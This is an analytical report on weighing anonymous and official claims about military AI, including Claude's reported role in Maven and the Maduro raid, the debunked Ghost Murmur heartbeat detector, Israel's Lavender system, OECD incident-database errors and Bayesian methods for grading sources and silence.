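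Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) said that American officials had known within hours that their military was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in the claim. But the claim is close to what American reporters were hearing, since one of CNN's sources had already said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

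### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly confirmed that the American military was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in the campaign, and said that people made the final decisions. He did not name Claude. Five people told The Washington Post that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven, and the newspaper reported that Claude partly powered the American version. Published accounts disagree about what Claude did there.

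| Account | Claude's reported role |
|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | Does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" |
| The Washington Post, 11 March | Partly powers Maven, which suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them |
| Albergotti, 18 March | Scans and summarises documents for Maven, which can suggest targets |
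| The Decoder | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |

The first three accounts are just about compatible. Maven has many parts, and Claude might summarise reports about a site while another part adds the site to a list. The fourth is much harder to reconcile with the first. The Decoder credits the figure to earlier reports rather than to its own source, and a detail was probably lost in the retelling. The Washington Post describes Maven as suggesting the targets. Shortening "Maven, which uses Claude" to "Claude" would attribute the choice of targets to a chatbot that may only have read documents.

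"Suggested" is also ambiguous here, because software that picks entries from an existing list suggests targets in a much weaker sense than software that finds new ones in raw imagery. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with its own number. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the Minab site had not already been in the military's plans. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the newspaper could not find out whether the school was one of them.

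When Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March, its lawyers argued that the Pentagon had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools. They cited press reports for this, so the filing isn't independent confirmation from the company.

The public still doesn't know whether Maven ranked the school as a target, whether Claude processed any document about it, or who approved the strike. Unnamed sources have made a good case that old data was the main cause. They haven't ruled out that AI played a part, but nobody has produced evidence that AI caused the strike.

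### Ghost Murmur

Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E on 3 April 2026. Rescuers reached the pilot within hours, but the second crew member, a colonel, hid in the mountains for about two days. CIA director John Ratcliffe told a White House briefing on 6 April that the agency had confirmed the colonel was alive in a mountain crevice, "still invisible to the enemy, but not to the CIA", in words quoted by the Israeli technology site CTech. Ratcliffe also spoke of "exquisite technologies" that no other intelligence service had, according to Hettena (2026), in *The CIA “Ghost Murmur” Story is Probably Bullshit*, but he did not say what they were.

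A day later, the *New York Post* published an account that Legal Insurrection's *One Heartbeat, One Target* (2026) attributes to two sources. They described Ghost Murmur, a secret CIA device that used "long-range quantum magnetometry" to detect a human heartbeat and AI to separate the signal from background noise. They also said that Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's division for secret projects, had built it. One source said that in the right conditions, "if your heart is beating, we will find you".

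Between them, the two sources claimed that the secret system existed, that the CIA had used it, that it had found the airman, and that it worked over long distances. If the last claim were true, the system would be far ahead of anything publicly known.

Outsiders can rarely test such a claim, but they can test this one because the device would have to obey ordinary physics. Quantum magnetometers exist and can measure extremely weak magnetic fields, including the heart's. Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* quotes John Wikswo, a Vanderbilt University physicist who has measured the heart's field since the 1970s, as saying that the field is "just barely detectable" about 10 centimetres from the source.

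From there it fades very quickly. The field of a simple magnet falls with the cube of the distance, so a detector that moves ten times as far away receives a signal 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times weaker. Starting at 10 centimetres:

- At 1 metre, the detector is 10 times as far away and the signal is 1,000 times weaker.
- At 1 kilometre, it is 10,000 times as far away and the signal is a trillion times weaker.
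- At 40 miles, it is about 640,000 times as far away and the signal is roughly 270,000 trillion times weaker.

A secret sensor much more sensitive than the public ones would still have a short range, because the field falls with the cube of distance and range therefore grows only with the cube root of sensitivity. If today's sensors can barely detect a heart at 10 centimetres, one that was a million times more sensitive would reach 100 times as far, or 10 metres. Chad Orzel, a physicist at Union College, allows in *On Murmuring Ghosts* that some fields might fall only with the square of distance, while others fall even faster than the cube. With the square, the same hypothetical sensor would reach 100 metres, which would still make it useless for searching a mountain range.

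Adding AI doesn't make the idea workable. Software is good at finding a faint pattern in noisy data, but only if the sensor has recorded it. Orzel thinks that anything else nearby, including the hearts of sheep, dogs and jackrabbits, would swamp a signal this small.

The 40-mile figure, which appears in many accounts of the device, seems to have come from somewhere else. According to the Military.com article *Ghost Murmur*, Trump told the briefing that American personnel could see "something moving" on a mountainside at night from as far as 40 miles away. That sounds more like a thermal camera than a heartbeat detector, and neither Trump nor Ratcliffe identified the technology. Yet the same article goes on to treat heartbeats at dozens of miles as the central claim about Ghost Murmur, so the two stories had merged even in a sceptical account. (Removing the 40 miles doesn't save the device,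 which would already fail at one kilometre.)

When the *Post* asked Trump about the system, he praised the CIA and said, "Nobody even knows what it is." Evans (2026), in a sceptical blog post, thought Trump appeared to confirm the story. This is very weak confirmation, because Trump didn't mention hearts or magnetism and his answer would fit almost any secret equipment.

The airman could also have been found by much more ordinary means, because he was carrying a Combat Survivor Evader Locator, a Boeing-made emergency beacon that American aircrew have used since 2009. According to the Miami Herald, US officials identified the beacon and Trump described the airman using it. In the *Post*'s version, he came out of hiding to use the beacon, and Ghost Murmur then picked up his location. With the beacon in use, there was little need for Ghost Murmur to find him.

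Orzel's best guess is that a press officer made up the story to see how much reporters would believe. But he also suspects that the military was hiding some other signalling technology, or that the description of a real device became garbled as it passed from its users to officials to a reporter. Deliberate deception is plausible. During the same rescue, the CIA spread word inside Iran that it had already found the man, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Mahnken, the former Pentagon planner, has openly recommended hinting at capabilities that may not exist. None of that shows that the CIA planted this story, and it seems at least as likely that people garbled it by mistake.

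Physics doesn't rule out that the CIA has a secret sensor or that AI helped in the search, but it makes the device the two sources described almost impossible to believe. The sources may have been sincere, or even had access to something real, and still been wrong about how it worked.

### Lavender

The Israeli case has much better-placed witnesses. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

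They described Lavender, a machine-learning program that learned the characteristics of known militants and then looked for them in the rest of Gaza's population. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People with high enough scores became potential targets. The officers supplied several figures:

- At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.
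- An officer might spend about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was male.
- The program was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to the army's own check of several hundred names.
- The army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people the program marked, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. This estimate is rough, since a check of 300 names that found 10% wrong would be compatible with anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes. The number of people marked also depended on the cut-off score officers chose, and a lower cut-off would probably let in more errors. Not everyone marked became the target of a strike.

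The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system the reporters described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The army therefore acknowledges that a tool with information on suspected militants exists, so the dispute is about what the tool does and how officers treat its output.

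Abraham shared the officers' accounts with *The Guardian* in advance, and it published them on the same day as *+972*. Both reports therefore relied on the same six sources, although the timing made it look as if two newsrooms had found the story independently.

Better corroboration came about a week later, when *The Guardian* reported on an already public video of a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, introduced as Colonel Yoav, led data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He explained how software could start with the known members of a militant group and find others who resembled them, which he called "data science magic powder". He said that the army had used it in Gaza in May 2021, and stressed that people made the decisions. So one of the army's own officers had described much the same kind of system 14 months before the army's denial.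 He doesn't seem to have called it Lavender, and it may have been an earlier program. But an officer describing his own unit's work, before there was any controversy to respond to, is strong evidence that Israel had such software.

In December 2024, *The New York Times* supported the claim about civilian deaths. After interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, it reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed. The *Times* had far more sources than Abraham, but its report supports a claim about the orders people gave, not about how well the software worked.

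The evidence for the 20-second checks and the 10% error rate still comes mainly from the original six officers. There is no strong reason to think they invented either figure. But six officers can't describe what every unit did in a long war, and outsiders may learn little about practice a year later from a rushed check in October 2023. The army has not published its test of the program, although it could.

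### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. About six weeks later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed people, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid itself, not only in preparing for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used its model in any particular operation.

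The sources claimed only that the military used Claude, which is the second of the five kinds of claim, and even that has not been officially confirmed. It is easy to believe, because Claude was part of the widely used Maven Smart System, so someone who worked on the raid probably used it. But because the system was so widely used, the claim is weak evidence of what Claude did.

The story also appeared during a dispute over what Anthropic would let the Pentagon do with its models. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, and presented this as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. An official who wanted to portray the company as an unreliable supplier would have had a reason to bring up the raid, but could still be right about Claude.

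Other writers have since come close to saying what role Claude played. Albergotti mentions Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that military AI is mostly designed to help find. He is describing AI in general, including the vision software that the Pentagon had before Claude existed. But someone who has read the earlier reports could easily conclude from his sentence that Claude tracked Maduro down, which the sources for the original story did not claim.

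The raid also produced a stranger rumour. Legal Insurrection introduces Ghost Murmur by recalling a surviving Venezuelan guard's account of a "sonic weapon" that instantly disabled the defenders. People want to know how a successful secret operation worked, and they may accept a sensational explanation if no ordinary one is available.

### How a claim becomes data

Claims tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. The *Post* attributed its report on Ghost Murmur to unnamed sources. By 9 April, Business Today (2026), citing the *Post*, had reported that the CIA "announced" Ghost Murmur, though the CIA had made no such announcement.

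A news report based on anonymous sources can then enter a database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify them. It labels an event an "incident" if an AI system led to actual harm, and a "hazard" if harm was only plausible. Researchers can use such entries to count how often AI goes wrong.

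The OECD's *CIA Uses AI System 'Ghost Murmur' to Rescue Downed Pilot in Iran* records the device as real and the rescue as its first operational use. The AI-written explanation acknowledges "some uncertainty" about what the system can do, but then treats the success of the rescue as confirmation, although a successful rescue does not show that the device worked. The entry classes the event as an AI incident on the grounds that the system prevented an injury, although an incident is supposed to involve harm. The entry was still online on 23 November, more than seven months after physicists explained why the device could not work as described.

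OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* is worse, because it contradicts itself. According to its summary, as it stood on 19 March, an American military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused an error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. According to the explanation underneath, no harm has occurred, so the entry classes the event as a hazard. The articles it lists are all Italian. Most are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and one opinion piece refers to a fatal targeting error. The software seems to have grouped them as one event, then taken the headline from the opinion piece and the classification from the others.

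Eight days earlier, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A researcher adding up deaths from military AI in 2026 could count between 165 and 180 from this entry, or zero, depending on which field they used.

Both pages carry notices that the text is AI-generated and is not the OECD's official view. These warnings help people who read the pages, but they are easily lost when someone copies many entries into a spreadsheet.

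Two entries are too few to estimate the monitor's error rate, but both exaggerate what AI did, and the monitor's search method plausibly favors such errors. It searches for news about AI, so it will pick up an article that blames AI for a strike. It will miss the correction if the later article, about an old database and a missing fence, doesn't mention AI.

### What held up for each kind of claim

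Anonymous sources were good evidence that a system existed when they had used it themselves. The Israeli officers described a program much like the one in the colonel's lecture. The two sources for Ghost Murmur may also have had direct knowledge, but no other evidence supports the existence of the device they described.

**Use.** Anonymous sources' claims about the use of military AI have also held up reasonably well. Cooper confirmed that the military used AI in Iran but did not name Claude. The Maduro story is plausible but remains unconfirmed.

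The reports conflict most on Claude's role. Three well-informed news organisations, writing within a week of one another, disagreed on whether it helped to find targets or summarised documents. Classified compartments are probably part of the reason. A log of what the software produced on 28 February would settle the question, but more sources of the same kind might not.

**Performance.** Only the Lavender sources gave an error rate, which came from the army's own check. Outsiders have never seen that check, but the figure is still much stronger evidence than an impression. The performance claim for Ghost Murmur was far more impressive, but no evidence supported it.

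**Comparison with public systems.** Of the four stories, only Ghost Murmur implied a large secret lead over public systems, and it did not hold up. The four cases therefore provide no good evidence of such a lead, though one failed story doesn't show that none exist.

Evidence from outside the anonymous reporting did most to settle these stories. A video identified the missile at Minab, an inverse-cube law ruled out the heartbeat detector, and a colonel's lecture undermined the Israeli denial. The Maduro story has had no such outside check, and the public knows hardly more about Claude's part in the raid than it did in February.

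## How much should an anonymous claim, or silence, change an estimate?

Few anonymous stories about military AI are checked against evidence as good as the video of the missile at Minab. Until such evidence appears, readers have to decide how much to believe each one. Intelligence services have the same problem with their own informants, and their rules for handling it are public.

### Grading the source and the claim

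The best-known system for grading intelligence reports is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
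| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The letter depends on the source's record, with F for a source the service has never used. The number depends on how the claim fits with what the service already knows. To give a 1, the officer must be certain that the report has a different origin from the existing information. If the officer can't be certain of that, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough, the claim gets a 2. A claim that flatly contradicts earlier reports gets a 5.

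The officer must judge the source and the claim separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. A claim from a usually reliable source gets a B6 if nobody can assess whether it is true.

Surprising claims score poorly on the number scale, which is a problem for anyone interested in secret technology. In 1973, a true report that GCHQ could encrypt messages without a shared secret key would have contradicted what nearly every cryptographer believed, so an officer could fairly have given it a 5.

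American analysts also have to explain their sources in words. The country's intelligence agencies are overseen by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists factors that analysts may need to describe, including the source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that somebody is deceiving the source. *Analytic Standards* also assigns probabilities to words, so "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%.

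An analyst's confidence is separate from the likelihood of an event. An analyst can give an event a 50% chance with high confidence, as with a coin toss, or with low confidence because there is hardly any evidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep the two distinct. The standards date from 2007, after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

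A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, tells analysts to cite the most original source they can use. That helps stop a claim from gaining weight each time another agency repeats it. The directive also encourages analysts to summarize which sources matter most and which really corroborate one another. But agencies must remove the sourcing from assessments they prepare for the public.

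### Grades a newspaper reader can't give

A newspaper reader has to give nearly every anonymous source an F. The reporter may have known the official for ten years and found him right every time, which would justify a B, but the reader won't learn that from the article. Most of ODNI's other factors are just as hard to judge from print.

| Factor | What the article usually prints | What it usually withholds |
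|---|---|---|
| Access | "A person familiar with the matter" | Whether the person used the system, read about it or heard about it from a colleague |
| Age | The date of publication | When the source last had access |
| Record | Nothing | Whether the source's earlier tips were right |
| Motive | Occasionally a hint | The source's employer, quarrels and permission to speak |
| Independence | The number of sources | Whether they all learned it from one document or person |

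The number is easier to assign. A reader can check a claim against physics, contracts, satellite images and earlier reports, so can often tell a 3 from a 5. Claims usually can't get a 1, because that grade depends on the last row of the table. For instance, the reports in March that the United States had hit the school at Minab came from officials describing a single inquiry, so together they deserved a 2. The video, which didn't come from those officials, raised the claim that the missile was American to a 1, but it didn't corroborate the claim that AI was an unlikely cause.

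Readers can judge the newspaper's track record instead of the source's. This works for subjects where the truth comes out quickly, such as cabinet appointments, but less well for classified AI, where most stories are never confirmed or refuted and even a careful newspaper has a short track record.

### How consistently people use the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an army field exercise in the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of those that were, 74% were graded B2, and in 87% the letter for the source's reliability matched the number for the information's accuracy (A1, B2, C3 and so on). Officers were apparently not judging the two separately. The paper then describes a more careful test.

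Samet gave written tasks to 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course. In one task, the captains saw only the letter rating the reliability of a report's source and estimated the chance that the report carried each number on the accuracy scale. Ten captains treated the two scales as independent. The other 27 expected a good letter to come with a good number, despite the army manual's instruction to treat the scales separately.

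Samet also asked the captains how likely a report was to be true, given only one grade. On average they took "fairly reliable" to mean 57%, but individual answers ran from 40% to 80%. For "not usually reliable" (D), they ran from 15% to 70%. One officer may therefore write D to mean "probably wrong" and another may read it as "probably right". The captains agreed closely on the order of the grades, though, and each was fairly consistent from one session to the next. The accuracy number affected their estimates more than the reliability letter did, since dropping two levels in reliability lowered the estimates about as much as dropping one level in accuracy.

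These were officers in training, judging bare codes with no report attached, so experienced analysts with real material might do better. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, describes a similar test of the modern American standards. When 41 postgraduates scored reports against a version of the standards, their agreement was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.61 in a second group that first spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report together, but that comparison used only ten reports, and the margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. Even after the practice, the students disagreed substantially about whether a report described its sources properly, which is the standard that matters most for anonymous claims.

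Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single number, the probability that the report is true. That would at least let people see when they disagree, but they would still need a method for getting from the evidence to the number.

### Bayes' rule

The usual method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give it in this form:

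odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an agency has a particular secret AI system. The inputs here and below are illustrative. A newspaper then reports, citing one unnamed official, that the system exists. The reader guesses that such a story would have a 30% chance of appearing if the system were real and a 3% chance if it weren't, perhaps because someone garbled a briefing. The likelihood ratio is 30 ÷ 3 = 10.

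1. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.
2. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 19.
3. That is a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 19), or about 34%.

The report has made the claim nearly seven times as likely, but the claim is still probably false. In ODNI's vocabulary, its probability has risen from the border of "almost no chance" to "unlikely".

A ratio of 10 is also quite generous, because it requires a source who is right about 91% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Samet's captains took "usually reliable" to mean 73% on average. At that accuracy, the ratio is 73 ÷ 27, or about 2.7, and the estimate rises only to about 12%.

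The starting estimate matters just as much. The claim that a heartbeat detector has Ghost Murmur's reported range might reasonably start at one in a million, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise that to only about one in ten thousand. Newspapers print false stories more often than that, so even a detailed report of something so unlikely is more often false than true.

The ratio also depends on which claim is being evaluated. If a report says the military used Claude in a raid, the ratio might be 10 for the claim that Claude was used. The ratio is close to 1 for the claim that Claude worked well there, because the same report would have appeared if the model had been useless.

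### Two reports, one source

Suppose a second newspaper confirms the first story. If its official learned of the system separately, the reader can multiply the odds by 10 again, to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

If the second newspaper spoke to the same official, the probability stays at 34%. Once that official has talked to one reporter, a second story is about as likely whether or not the system exists, so its ratio is 1. Most real cases probably fall between these two. For example, two officials may have attended the same briefing, in which case the second can confirm what the briefer said but not that it was true. A ratio of 2 for the second report would raise the probability to about 51%.

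The reader therefore has to guess how much the sources overlap, and in this example that guess can change the estimate by up to 50 percentage points. For Lavender, *+972* and *The Guardian* count as one source because they relied on the same six officers, while the colonel's earlier lecture counts separately.

Circular reporting made the case for invading Iraq in 2003 look stronger than it was. On 8 September 2002, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for enriching uranium. The same morning, Vice President Dick Cheney discussed the tubes on television and cited the story. The newspaper had got its information from Cheney's own administration, but a viewer could easily have counted the two as separate sources. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes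 were for ordinary artillery rockets, and American investigators concluded the same after the invasion.

The intelligence agencies had a similar problem with secret sources. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curve Ball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about the laboratories, citing four human sources. Curve Ball was the main one, and another was a defector whom the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already identified as a fabricator. Four independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a 5% estimate to 99.8%, while one such source would raise it to only 34%. Curve Ball was less reliable than that, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

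Marcoci and colleagues recount that the only American intelligence official to have met Curve Ball warned the CIA of doubts about his credibility. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would go ahead regardless of what Curve Ball had said, but added that the agency owed somebody a sentence or two of warning.

### Why junior sources did better on Iraq

Some reporters got the story largely right at the time. Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel worked for the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a chain of regional newspapers with less access to cabinet officials than *The New York Times*. They relied heavily on career staff in the intelligence agencies, the military and the diplomatic service, and in the autumn of 2002 they reported that many of these people doubted the case for war.

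Likelihood ratios help explain why these sources were worth more. A senior official who wants a war will probably say the evidence is strong whether or not it is. If the chance of that is 90% when the evidence is strong and 70% when it is weak, the ratio is about 1.3, and the statement should hardly change an estimate. A career analyst who tells a reporter that the evidence is weak is contradicting her superiors and risking her job, so few analysts will do it. But if 10% would when the evidence is weak and only 1% when it is strong, the ratio is 10.

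Career staff were also often closer to the raw material. A cabinet secretary reads a summary of a summary, which tends to leave out the doubts in the original. Likewise, an engineer who has watched a targeting model fail is better placed to describe its errors than the official who asks Congress to fund it.

Low rank doesn't guarantee that a source is right, though. The CIA analyst who did most to promote the theory about the tubes was also fairly junior. He knew less about centrifuges than the Energy Department's specialists did, so expertise seems to have mattered more than rank. The example also involves some hindsight, since people remember Knight Ridder because it was right. Resentful junior staff have surely misled plenty of reporters on stories that nobody now discusses.

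### Denials and "no comment"

An official response to a story is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is how often the agency would respond this way if the story were true, divided by how often it would do so if the story were false. The table starts from 34%, the estimate after the first anonymous report.

| Response | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
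| Denial, from an agency that denies most stories | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 26% |
| "No comment", from an agency that never comments | 100% | 100% | 1 | 34% |
| "No comment", from an agency that denies half of all false stories and no true ones | 100% | 50% | 2 | 51% |

The denial in the first row lowers the estimate only a little, because the agency would often deny a true story too. The agency in the last row never lies, so a denial from it would rule the story out. But because it would not deny a true story, each "no comment" from it makes the story more believable.

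This is why intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny anything, including stories they know to be false. American agencies call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA secretly used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. If an agency sticks to the policy, "no comment" has a ratio of 1 and readers can ignore it. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in the capture of Maduro or in any other operation, so its answer was almost no evidence either way. The policy is hard to keep up because officials badly want to deny embarrassing false stories.

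Young and colleagues studied how ordinary people interpret a refusal to answer. In their account, someone who stays silent may be torn between wanting others to believe something and not wanting to lie. To test this, they had 325 British adults read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member with no connection to the subject, and the setting was either parliament, where lying was illegal, or the street.

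Participants took silence as a bad sign when the politician would have liked to say yes, and more so when the politician was an expert or would have broken the law by lying. Predictions based on a separate group's starting beliefs explained 98% of the variation among the eight average answers. The study shows how people reason about silence, but not whether that reasoning leads them to the truth, because the tax reform was fictional.

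A spokesperson asked about classified AI may have two other innocent reasons to say nothing. The law may stop an official from confirming a leaked story, even one that makes the agency look good. The spokesperson may also not know the answer. The experiment did cover this second reason, and participants read less into a politician's silence when the politician was unlikely to know. Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi had involved AI, and that could well have been true.

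The exact wording of a denial also matters. The Israeli army's denial about Lavender counts against the existence of a program that picks people out. But the army acknowledged a database, and the denial is weak evidence about whether officers treated that database's output as a list of targets.

### When nobody reports anything

Most possible secret programmes have been neither leaked nor denied. Historians use the term "argument from silence" for concluding that an event didn't happen because no document mentions it, and many of them distrust the method. Silence can be weighed in the same way as a leak or a denial. It is strong evidence against a programme if a real one would almost certainly have come to light, but almost worthless if a real one would have stayed hidden anyway.

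Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a programme exists, or odds of 1 to 4, and assumes that nobody would report a programme that doesn't exist. If a real programme would go unreported 70% of the time, silence multiplies the odds by 0.7 and the estimate falls to about 15%. If a real programme would go unreported only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%.

The hard part is choosing between 70% and 10%. For the public to hear of a programme, somebody who knows about it must be willing to talk, a reporter must believe them, and an editor must decide to publish. If each step has a two-thirds chance, all three happen only about 30% of the time, which leaves the 70% chance of silence used above. People easily forget a step and so assume they would surely have heard. A big programme is also harder to hide, because it needs buildings and electricity that outsiders may notice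 even if nobody talks.

At the extreme, silence is equally likely whether or not the thing exists, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Young and colleagues recall Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect even if it were there. An unacknowledged special access programme with thirty carefully chosen staff may be a similar case. The reason to doubt either is the low starting estimate, and silence adds very little to that doubt.

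The ratio can also change over time. If the Pentagon's leak investigations have frightened sources, real programmes are now more likely to stay hidden. Suppose a real programme's chance of staying hidden has risen from 10% to 30%. Silence would then lower a 20% estimate to 7%, instead of to 2% as before.

### Grimes's leak-rate model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a way to calculate how long a secret should last. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the mathematics applies to any group with a secret. Each person in the group has the same tiny chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret is out after t years is:

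L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, gives the general formula for groups whose size changes. The original paper's version allowed the total chance of exposure to fall as members died, which is impossible, and Grimes (2016) replaced it in *Correction*. The formula for groups of constant size was unaffected, but it treats a yearly probability as a rate. As a result, it gives only a 63% chance of exposure within one year even if a billion people know the secret. This makes no practical difference for small groups.

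Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. The table applies that figure to three imaginary programmes after ten years of silence, again starting from a 20% chance that each exists.

| People who know | Chance that a real programme is still secret | Estimate after ten years of silence |
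|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.8% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 82% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4% | 1% |

On these figures, silence rules out a secret programme the size of Maven but is almost no evidence against one the size of a small compartment. The contrast between the rows is more reliable than the numbers in them, because p is poorly estimated. It comes from three scandals that all became public, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes secrets look harder to keep than they are.

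Grimes's choices bias the estimate in the other direction to some extent. He used the lowest of his estimates, and for the surveillance case he counted the NSA's whole staff of roughly 30,000, many of whom presumably knew nothing about it. This makes each person look more discreet than the people who did know were. Nobody can tell which error is larger without a list of the secrets that never came out.

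The model also gives everyone the same p, although a disillusioned contractor is much more likely to talk than a contented engineer who believes the work is legal and useful. And Grimes assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but the name "fast16" leaked in 2017 and nobody publicly explained what the program did until nine years later.

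## Is classified AI ahead of the commercial frontier or behind it?

The US government has almost certainly not built one of the most capable AI models in secret. Doing so takes thousands of people and as much electricity as a city, so a lack of public evidence is more informative than it would be for a secret programme with fifty staff. Classified US networks run general models built by companies, usually some time after their commercial release. Military AI involves more than general models, though, and the government is probably ahead in some areas.

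The table gives rough estimates for the United States. They are judgements based on the evidence below, not measurements.

| Layer | Classified systems compared with the commercial frontier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| General models | 1 to 12 months behind | Fairly high |
| Computing power for AI | Behind, probably by a factor of ten or more | Fairly high |
| Training data | Ahead on military subjects, but apparently little used for large models | Moderate |
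| Links to sensors and weapons | Ahead, with almost no commercial equivalent | Moderate |
| Finding software flaws | Level or slightly behind | Low |
| Running hacking operations | Ahead | Moderate |
| Codebreaking mathematics | Probably behind on one discovery of 2026, otherwise unknown | Low |

### General models

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had permission to operate there, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies' models took to reach Level 7.

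The Pentagon needed new suppliers because it had given itself six months to remove Claude. In early March it had formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir saying it was "simple to swap out the models". Replacing everything built around them is slower, because staff must disconnect each piece and any replacement needs security approval. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

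Officials have given inconsistent accounts of their progress in replacing Claude. In August they said that close to 100% of the systems that once used it had switched, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the figure at about 90% and expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier. The two percentages may count different things. Either way, the work took about six months even though the department's leaders badly wanted it done. If the Pentagon had owned an equally good model, it could have switched to that, though it might not have wanted to reveal a very secret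 model to Maven's 100,000 users.

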